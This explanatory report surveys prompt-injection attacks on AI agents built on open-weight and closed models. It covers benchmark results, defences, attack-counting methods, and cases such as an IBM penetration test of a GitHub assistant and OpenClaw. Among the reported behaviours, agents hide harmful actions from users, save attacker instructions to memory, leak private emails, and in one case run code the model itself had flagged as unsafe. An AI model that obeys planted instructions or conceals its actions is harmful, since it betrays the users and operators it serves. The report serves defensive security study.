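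The results for the derived models suggest that an integrator that picks a fine-tuned model shouldn't assume its parent's scores still apply. Both derived models did worse than their parents on hijacking, though the larger one did much better on extraction. OpenAI does not know why the scores generally fell, and it doesn't recommend these models for chat.

All of these tests concern conflicts between the system or developer message and the user. None involves instructions planted in tool text, so they are at best indirect evidence about whether models will obey instructions in a stranger's email. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested both kinds of conflict on 32 model configurations. On average, the models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of conflicts between system and user, but in only 69.6% of conflicts between the user and text returned by a tool. Models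 that did well on the first kind could still do badly on the second.

They also found that several models resisted unauthorised actions better than they resisted planted instructions to change the language or the facts of an answer. An email assistant with that weakness might refuse a stranger's planted instruction to forward the inbox but still include the stranger's false statement in a summary.

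NVIDIA trained and tested a newer open-weight model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), against malicious instructions planted in tool results. An automatic check counted an attack as successful if the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, with the attacker's chosen details. This test is much closer to the threat facing the email assistant than the gpt-oss tests are, though the check would not catch a falsified summary. The scores are not comparable with those for gpt-oss because the tests measure different things.

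### When outside text imitates a marker

An open-weight developer has to publish its chat template, because the model works properly only when its input has the format used in training. OpenAI, for instance, released the gpt-oss format and tokenizer along with instructions for using them. Attackers can read the same documents, so an integrator must assume that they know the exact role markers.

A correctly built product prevents outside text from forging message markers, because the real markers are special tokens that the tokenizer does not produce from a message's contents. With a closed model, the provider normally assembles the token sequence and is responsible for this protection. An integrator that runs an open-weight model itself takes on that responsibility, often using serving software that someone else wrote. If that software mishandles outside text, an email that imitates a marker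 could appear to the model as the start of a new message from the user or even the integrator. The instruction hierarchy would then favour the attacker, because the email's text would have the rank of the sender it imitates.

Integrators therefore have to insert all outside text as plain content, including file names, calendar entries and the output of other tools. This blocks only exact copies of the special tokens. Text can resemble a user message without containing any of them, and the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that this resemblance can be enough for a model to treat the text as the user's.

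### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that has a dependable solution. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the database command in advance, with placeholders for the values. The database receives the values separately and never interprets them as commands. If a customer types a database command into the name field, the database stores it as text.

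Wallace and colleagues cited that solution in 2024 as a model for what an instruction hierarchy could do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting as much. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the work of one of the centre's technical directors, argues that a parameterised query works because a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing. A language model only ever predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Labelling the data and training the model to respect the labels both try to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have, and so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind. (The standard catalogue of software weaknesses likewise gives prompt injection a separate entry, CWE-1427.)

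David C prefers to compare the model to what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that integrators should limit what a deceived model can do and avoid using one where they can't accept the remaining risk. Websites suffered years of SQL injection breaches before safer defaults became normal, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches in products that ignore prompt injection.

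### Could a model keep instructions and data apart?

Some researchers reply that current designs lack this distinction but that developers could build it in. The software around the model already tracks which text came from outside, so it could pass that information to the model through a channel that the text cannot alter. In an early proposal of this sort, Wu and colleagues added a second embedding to every token to show whether it belonged to the system prompt, the user's message, outside data or the model's own output.

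Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) went further in *ASIDE*. They rotated the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees and left instruction tokens unchanged, so the word "forward" has a different representation in an email than in a request. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the ordinary Alpaca examples, which contained no attacks. The rotated versions scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than conventional ones on a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on average in one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% in another. The earlier approach of Wu and colleagues brought almost no improvement in these comparisons.

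An integrator would have to retrain a model to use ASIDE. Penman's method leaves the released weights unchanged and adds small trained components that alter the model's internal activity wherever the software has marked text as untrusted. Only someone who runs the weights can add these components. With untrusted text marked, Qwen3.5-9B followed 1.2% of the harmless planted instructions instead of 71.7%, and the hijacking rate on AgentDojo fell from 12.8% to zero. The model remained about as useful as before.

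These are substantial improvements, and they weaken the claim that a model can't represent the difference between instructions and data. But they don't yet separate the two as reliably as a parameterised query does. An attacker cannot forge or remove Penman's marks, but the model's response to a mark is still learned, and the attacker's text can influence it. When an attacking model rewrote its injections to get around the defence, it succeeded on 10.8% of items. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items. That fell to 14% after Penman trained the added components against such attacks. Access to the weights is a realistic assumption for an open-weight model, although an integrator could keep its own added components private.

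Another difficulty would remain even with better engineering inside the model, because an email can properly be either information or a request, whereas a customer's name is never a command to a database. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email that asks for a release date. If the user wants a summary, the assistant should only report what the email says. If the user tells it to answer new mail, it should deal with the request within the company's rules. Even with a perfect label showing that an outsider wrote the email, the model would still have to work out how far the user meant to let outsiders' requests determine its actions.

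## How often are open-weight models hijacked in tests?

Nothing in the design of current models stops them from following planted instructions, so only testing can show how often they do. Published results for open-weight models vary widely. In one test, publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. In another, an automated attacker hijacked Qwen3.6-35B in 84% of scenarios. The models may differ that much, but the tests also used different methods for choosing attacks and counting results.

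### What an attack success rate counts

Studies use different denominators to calculate attack success rates. Suppose researchers try 100 planted texts in each of 40 scenarios, and 40 of the 4,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 scenarios. The success rate is 1% per attempt but 50% per scenario, because at least one attempt worked in half of the scenarios. The per-attempt rate describes how often a typical attempt succeeds, while the per-scenario rate describes how many situations a persistent attacker could exploit.

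The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Some studies use fixed attacks, which send every model the same texts, often ones that have long been public. Others use adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular model. CAISI measured the difference in January 2025 on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model. In AgentDojo's simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, to develop new attacks on some of the user's tasks, and tested them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and team-chat environments, which they weren't designed for.

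A model may also respond differently to the same text each time, so the number of tries affects the result. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks once each, the average success rate was 57%. With 25 tries, it rose to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them. An agent that could be hijacked only into sending the email could therefore have the same score as one that could be hijacked only into stealing the files.

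Finally, studies define a successful attack differently. Some count any harmful tool call, some require the agent to complete the attacker's whole task, and some also require it to hide what it did from the user. A model hijacked 5% of the time in one study may therefore be more vulnerable than a model hijacked 20% of the time in another. Comparing models within a single test is much safer, though the conditions may still favour some of them.

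### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with three closed American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4) and one open-weight American model, gpt-oss. The evaluation included hijacking tests, but most of its 19 benchmarks measured ability.

Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on U.S. frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent users' login credentials to the attacker.

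CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of testing DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The result is therefore more relevant to self-hosted products than a test of DeepSeek's chatbot would be, because the downloadable weights don't include any filters that DeepSeek might add for its own customers.

A ratio of 12 shows a large difference but not how often either group failed. It would fit rates of 12% and 1%, or of 60% and 5%, which would mean very different things to an integrator. CAISI also mostly compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, because a presidential plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The gap could therefore reflect how DeepSeek trained its models and have little to do with publishing the weights.

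### The Gray Swan competition

The broadest comparison comes from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Four were open-weight: Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, and SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injection.

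The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots. Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which the user had made a legitimate request. The participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to use it to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action in its next turn.

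In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed it. The second check reflects how people use agents, since few users read a long log of tool calls. It also makes the success rates lower than in tests that count only the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but both took and concealed it in only 8.5%. The unconcealed actions would still have harmed the user, though the user might have noticed them sooner.

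In the competition, attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. All four open-weight models had lower rates than Gemini, including Kimi K2 at 4.8%, but they were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

The four open-weight models can be roughly compared by how many successful attacks Dziemian and colleagues kept for later testing. They kept up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, so a high total means that people broke the model repeatedly in many scenarios. The totals were 276 for Qwen3 VL, 253 for DeepSeek V3.1, 217 for SecAlign and 211 for Kimi K2. The last three could not read images, so they skipped the eight screenshot scenarios, which lowered their totals. Among the closed models, the totals ran from 44 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 163 and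 Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 315. The open-weight models were thus closer to the weaker closed models than to the stronger ones.

Even the best model looks less secure when successes are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. About 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 60 successes, but these covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four pilot scenarios. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario tested on those models.

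Participants in the competition saw random names in place of the models' real ones, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, which helped make the comparison fair. But participants chose where to spend their effort, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. A small difference between two models could therefore come from what a few skilled people happened to try.

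Anthropic proposed the competition and helped design the scenarios, along with OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic's models then did best. That isn't evidence of bias, especially since the models were given random names, but no Chinese developer was among the study's named partners. A competition that none of the ranked companies helped plan would help test whether the ranking holds.

### Which attacks work on other models

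After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed their 2,679 retained attacks against all 13 models and two others. Three of the text-only models and the version of Kimi K2 added for this test received a slightly smaller set.

| Model | Weights | Share of replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
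| Kimi K2 without thinking | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. They also make the models that people had seldom broken look safer by comparison, because each model was retested on the attacks that had worked on it. The set contained 344 such attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 for Claude Opus 4.5.

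Kimi K2 was the only model tested both with and without "thinking", or written reasoning. Thinking seemed to help a little, lowering the hijacking rate from 35% to 30%. The benefit may be larger, because the test set included 211 attacks that people had developed against the thinking version and none developed against the other. But one model is too few to show that thinking generally protects against injection.

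In the replays, attacks also transferred mainly from more robust models to more vulnerable ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong training, and that many models share such weaknesses. One participant's family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

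An attacker targeting a product built on an open-weight model can practise on the downloaded weights, and can also reuse an attack developed against a stronger closed model.

A successful attack did not always work again, even on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model in the replay, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model would resist the same text next time.

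### What a low rate means over many attempts

An outsider can usually try more than once, so the overall chance of a hijack can be higher than a 0.5% success rate per attempt suggests. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate in the competition was 0.5%. At that rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one success. At Kimi K2's rate of 4.8%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99%. An attacker would need about 138 attempts for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, roughly ten times the 14 or so needed against Kimi K2.

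This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. A model that ignores an email once will often ignore the same email again. An attack's chance of success also depends heavily on the scenario. A product may withstand far more than 138 attempts if it resembles one of the 24 scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but it may fail almost at once if it resembles a scenario in which attacks succeeded easily.

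The formula overestimates the success rate in CAISI's experiment with repeated attempts. If every attack had independently had a 57% chance of success on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, but the measured rate was 80%. Some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others, so repetition helped less than the average suggested. However, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

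The competition also gave attackers more information than an outsider normally has. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could read the agent's response. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

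An attacker could still realistically make many attempts, for example by sending one email to each of a hundred customers of the same product. The attacker might not care whose assistant is hijacked, and each customer would see only one strange message.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that an open-weight model can resist widely circulated attacks. The agents worked in a simulated office, where CAISI planted instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendars and documents. For each model, task and type of content, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks. It then measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios, and GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

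CAISI chose the attack that worked best on each model, which made this test harder than one that sends a single standard attack to every model. But all 31 attacks were public, so a developer could have trained a model to resist them or similar ones.

In a second test, CAISI used its automated attack system and recorded the success rate of the best attack found so far as the number of candidates grew. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models.

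The second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the planted text, with five independent runs for each model. A model could do well on that task and badly on another. CAISI says, with suitable caution, that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. Z.ai reported no hijacking results of its own.

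CAISI also tested the two groups of models under different conditions. The closed models ran with their developers' system-level safeguards on, as they would for the public. CAISI added no safeguards to the open-weight models, to match what a company gets when it hosts them itself. This is a fair comparison of what customers get by default, but it is less suitable for comparing the models themselves, because some of the closed models' advantage may have come from separate filters.

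### Results from October and November 2026

Three more recent studies found less uniform results. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, with 56 attacks and no added defences. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model.

Hijack rates for the seven open-weight models ranged from 10.4% for Qwen3-4B to 29.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Their simple average was 20.2%, compared with 19.2% for the twelve closed models. The closed Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview had the highest rate, at 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. Excluding that model raises the closed average to 20.7%, slightly above the open-weight average. The study provides little evidence about the strongest open-weight models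 because the ones it tested were small and mostly several generations old.

In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and asked whether the attacker's goal changes the result. In most tests, the planted instruction has nothing to do with the user's request, such as changing a password while the agent is arranging a payment. This study also used instructions close to the request, such as making the same payment on the wrong date or for a larger amount. The table gives the share of places in AgentDojo's tasks where at least one of three attempts succeeded.

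| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful version of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

SecAlign is open-weight. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi come from companies known for publishing weights, but Gong and colleagues tested them through the companies' own services. Kimi K3 did as well as Claude Opus 5 when the attacker's goal was unrelated to the task, but it was hijacked more than twice as often when the goal was an incorrect version of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol also did well against unrelated goals, but did about as badly as DeepSeek against incorrect versions of the task.

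Some of the increase may come from differences in how the tests measured success. Most near-target attacks counted as successful if the agent made the specified tool call, while unrelated attacks had to change the simulated environment. The researchers also turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, the two models with the highest rates for incorrect tasks, and set it to low for the other models from commercial services. The higher rates without reasoning are consistent with the small benefit of thinking seen with Kimi K2, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning settings.

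The starkest difference between an open and a closed model comes from *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which tested the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 5.5 on AgentDojo. It counted a scenario as broken if any hijacking attempt in it succeeded.

| Attack | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack, one attempt | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| Most successful adaptive attacker for each model | 84.1% | 6.2% |

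The models look fairly similar under the fixed attack but very different under the adaptive attackers. The number of attempts favoured Qwen, since the best attacker against it had 41 per scenario, while the best ones against Haiku had more than 500. The attacker that broke 84.1% of Qwen's scenarios broke only 5.2% of Haiku's with up to 100 attempts. Haiku's 6.2% represents six of just 97 scenarios. That figure is likely to be off by a few percentage points, but an error that small could not account for the gap.

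### Why do closed models often do better?

Training is the most convincing explanation. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Replayed attacks succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against its predecessor. A developer can evidently make a model much more robust from one version to the next, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that developers of open-weight models can too.

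Some closed developers may have put more effort into defending against prompt injection, and they can also learn from attacks on their own services. The competition's organisers shared attack data, including attacks on open-weight models, with the laboratories that took part. But special training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks. SecAlign did well against unrelated goals in AgentDojo, but near-target attacks succeeded far more often, and participants in the competition broke it repeatedly.

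Larger models did not consistently resist attacks better than smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that they did in the Llama and Gemma families, but the order was reversed for Qwen. The smallest Qwen model, which was also the newest, had the lowest hijacking rate. General ability was only weakly related to robustness in their study, and the competition results showed no statistically significant relationship between the two. Size could still matter indirectly, for instance if developers spend more on security training for their largest models. Companies do not publish the sizes of most closed models, so outsiders cannot test this properly.

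System-level safeguards, such as filters that inspect text before it reaches the model, explain part of the gap in some tests, but not all of it. The competition's organisers asked companies to switch such filters off, and the Claude and GPT models still did better than the open-weight ones. In CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the closed models' safeguards were on, so their results reflect both their training and any protection their developers added. An integrator that hosts its own model has to add these safeguards itself.

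The choice of tests affects both the size of the gap and the ranking of the models. GLM-5.2 looked as secure as possible under public attacks, and only the adaptive test separated it from the closed models. The difference between Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly disappeared under a single fixed attack. The results also depend on which models researchers compare. A comparison of a small open-weight model with a company's best closed one is better evidence about those two models than about the effect of publishing weights. The 2025 models in the competition also now have successors.

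Even a good test of a model may not predict how it behaves in a particular product. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple command-line harness and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 22% succeeded again. The most vulnerable models in the original harness were not always the most vulnerable in the commercial agents.

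## How does a hijacked model cause harm in a deployed product?

An attack that works in one product may fail in another that runs the same model, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they moved attacks between coding agents. One reason is that a model only writes text, so whether a hijacked model does damage depends on what the surrounding software does with that text and which accounts and files the software can reach.

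### From planted text to harm

The email assistant causes harm when the model reads a stranger's email and writes the tool call requested in it. The software then executes the call, and the user's permissions allow it to send the message.

Breaking the chain at any step prevents the harm, but different people control different steps. The model developer's training affects how often the model writes the call the attacker wants. The integrator decides which outside text reaches the model and which calls the software executes without further checks. The integrator also asks for permissions, and the user grants them.

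The fault in an incident can therefore lie in three places. The model is at fault if it follows instructions in text when the context indicated that the text came from an untrusted source. The surrounding software is at fault if it presents that text misleadingly or executes a call it should have rejected. The permissions are at fault if they gave the agent more access than its task required.

The harm depends largely on what the model is permitted to do. The same planted email might produce a false summary in an assistant that can only read, a leak in one that can send mail, and a compromised computer in one that can run programs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that design choices about memory, tool authorisation and delegation between agents can contain a weakness or amplify it. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that memory, web access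 and similar additions make agents much easier to attack than a model on its own.

### Three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. A mailbox alone meets all three, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. In other products, the way to send data out is easier to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still load an image from a web address or show the user a link, and either can carry data to an attacker's server.

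Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This protects the data even if the model is just as likely to follow planted instructions. But users who combine tools from several suppliers don't get such fixes, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

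Theft is only one kind of harm. An attacker who wants to delete files or insert a flaw into a program may need only an agent that reads untrusted text and has a tool that can change something, even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send anything out. It is therefore safer to read the third condition broadly, as any way for the agent to act.

A product can also gain dangerous abilities after its user has approved it. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a study of connectors, the ready-made links between assistants and services such as Gmail or Slack. The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 of them, and 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could.

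The harm may also come long after the agent reads the planted text. In another study that The Next Web describes, researchers sent a single email to an agent that keeps notes between conversations. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its memory without warning the user. Those instructions could affect later sessions that had nothing to do with the email.

### A penetration test of a GitHub assistant

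*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, IBM Research, May 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of this chain in a product built on open models. It describes two penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, that the team carried out in 2025.

The first product was a proprietary assistant for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories and report problems in posts called issues. It ran on several open models that its operator hosted. Eykholt and colleagues do not name the product or the models. They attacked a copy in an isolated environment, so the attack harmed no customers.

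The assistant starts work when a repository's owner adds a special tag to an issue. The software sends the issue, its comments and a copy of the repository to one or more agents, which look for the faulty code and suggest a fix. A vote or another model picks the best suggestion. If the owner has asked for edits, more agents write the new code, and the software posts it for a developer to approve.

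Anyone allowed to open an issue could attempt this attack, and in a public repository that is normally anyone with a GitHub account. They can't change the code or start the assistant, so they have to plant their instructions and wait for an owner to apply the tag. The owner then sets off the attack with an ordinary request, just as the email user does by asking for a summary. Eykholt and colleagues also considered a malicious owner, who could put hostile material in the repository itself and use the assistant to attack the company hosting it.

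The assistant compared the error messages in the issue with the code instead of trying to reproduce the reported bug. When the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its own copy of the code to match. The real repository stayed unchanged at that point, but the assistant based its recommendations on the altered copy, so it could propose a change that introduced a security hole in that project or in software that depended on it.

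Attackers could also refine an injection on a repository of their own before trying it on a more valuable project, because anyone could use the assistant and it posted detailed comments even when an attack failed. They could do this without learning which models the product used.

The development team regarded the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but this form of human approval failed for two reasons. GitHub shows people a formatted version of an issue, while the assistant read the raw text, which can contain instructions that the formatted page does not show. An owner could therefore read the whole page carefully and still approve an attack. The owner also applied the tag before the model had decided what to do, so there was no specific action to judge.

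A developer could still reject the proposed code at the end, which gave the repository some protection. This review did not protect the hosting platform, because the assistant had already run its commands while analysing the issue.

The assistant could run commands on its server. The development team permitted the commands that the assistant often used in benchmark tests, except those they considered dangerous, and prohibited certain options in the rest. But the software checked only whether a command's text matched known patterns, and some of the permitted commands have lesser-known features that can start other programs. The testers used those features to run code of their choosing. They could do this through an issue, without special rights to the repository.

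The hosting platform ran the assistant in a container, which is meant to separate a program from the rest of a server. But the container could connect to a machine outside the company, and this gave the testers direct control of the container. From there they could reach internal cloud storage that held copies of the repositories registered with the assistant. An issue planted in one project could therefore expose the code of other projects.

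The company's monitoring did not flag any of this because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The development team had assumed the infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications. But ordinary applications offer a fixed set of functions, while this one wrote and ran new commands in response to text from strangers.

Eykholt and colleagues promptly reported their findings to the relevant stakeholders, with technical details to help them fix the problems. They do not say whether those stakeholders included the models' developers.

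### Dividing the fault

Eykholt and colleagues do not assign the fault step by step, but their account gives enough detail to attempt it.

| Step | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| The issue reached the model | The model received text that the owner could not see | Software |
| The model acted on the issue | It believed a stranger's report over the code and followed the instructions in it | Model, and partly software |
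| The server ran the command | The checks missed what permitted commands could do | Software |
| The testers reached other repositories | The container had network and storage access that the task did not require | Permissions |
| The activity went unnoticed | The monitoring trusted anything that came from inside | Software |

The second row is the most debatable. A model that kept a stranger's report separate from its instructions would have resisted the attack better, but the integrator had also built a process that relied on the report without testing it. Eykholt and colleagues did not compare different models in the same assistant, so it is hard to say how much a better model would have helped.

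Better models would probably not have solved the problem completely. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that an outsider could plant instructions in a code project and make a coding agent run malicious code when its user asked for a security review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the affected combinations as Claude Code with three Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.5. All four models are closed. AI Now concludes that developers can't fix the flaw in the model itself. It also doubts that human approval is a reliable safeguard, since people who face many approval requests under time pressure tend to stop reading them.

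Some failures have little to do with the model. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was a platform where customers could build their own chatbots. A debugging page let customers run any code on the company's servers without involving the model, so even a model with perfect judgement could not have prevented it. The testers also found a second route, which such a model would have blocked. When they asked the model to write code that would open a connection to the outside, it identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

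The integrator was responsible for most of the damage in the GitHub assistant. Tighter checks and better isolation (covered in the section on integrators) would have protected the other repositories even with the same models. But those repairs would not protect other products built on the same weights, whose models may be just as easily misled by a false bug report. One incident can therefore call for two reports, one to the integrator about the command checks and the storage, and one to the model developer about the kind of text that misled the model.

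### OpenClaw: a bug and a built-in risk

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers with a closed or open-weight model of their choice. It takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages as its user. It became popular within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026.

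OpenClaw had an ordinary software bug with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a link without checking it and sent the user's stored access token there. If a user clicked a malicious link, an attacker could take the token, change OpenClaw's settings and run programs on the user's machine. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that the maintainers fixed the bug in a version released on January 30, 2026.

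The flaw behind that attack was entirely in the software, and a single update fixed it. The attack didn't require a model to read or obey anything, so it would have worked with any model, and reporting it to a model developer would have been pointless.

The other problem has no such fix. OpenClaw usually runs with all its user's rights, and by default its main session is not in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). Eykholt and colleagues note that a planted instruction could in theory make the agent change its own settings or code and switch off its protections. If the computer grants administrator rights without a password, the attacker could then change users' passwords and keep control. They consider this a different kind of problem from CVE-2026-25253 because it results from letting the agent act as its user.

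OpenClaw largely accepts that description in its own security documentation. As of May 2026, it told users to assume one trusted operator for each installation, and the default settings let the agent run commands on the host computer without asking. OpenClaw calls this default intentional. It usually closes reports of successful prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a sandbox or another documented barrier.

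That policy makes sense for the maintainers, who can't fix every model a user might choose. But in *Prompt injection*, OpenClaw warns that web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. An owner who keeps the default settings is therefore relying heavily on the model to resist those instructions.

OpenClaw offers sandboxes and lists of permitted tools and contacts. Eykholt and colleagues found these difficult to configure, because rules can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, and it is hard to see which rule takes precedence. A user can weaken a protection by mistake, and an automatic audit may miss the error because it can't compare the settings with what the user intended. The fault is then in the permissions, though the software made the mistake easy to make.

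OpenClaw also protects self-hosted models from outside text that imitates role markers. It removes the known markers of several open-weight model families from that text before the model reads it. If an integrator omits this step and an attack succeeds, the software is at fault, even though the model appears to have followed a stranger's instructions.

### The same software with different models

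OpenClaw accepts many models, so researchers can change the model and keep the rest of the software the same. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports results from 205 test cases run with both the closed GPT-5.4 mini and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Attack success rates rose in more categories with Kimi, and because the software was the same, this suggests that the difference came from the models. But both versions were weak at refusing to explore the systems around them, so switching to GPT-5.4 mini would not have made the agent safe.

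In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of harm involving a named open-weight model. They ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks with email accounts, the chat service Discord and unrestricted access to commands, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. This was a laboratory study with consenting participants, so it shows what can happen in a realistic set-up rather than documenting an attack on the public.

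Several attacks needed no technical skill. One researcher told a Kimi agent called Ash that a deadline was close and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine messages. Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for its owner's social security number. But when asked for the emails themselves, it sent them with the number and bank details included.

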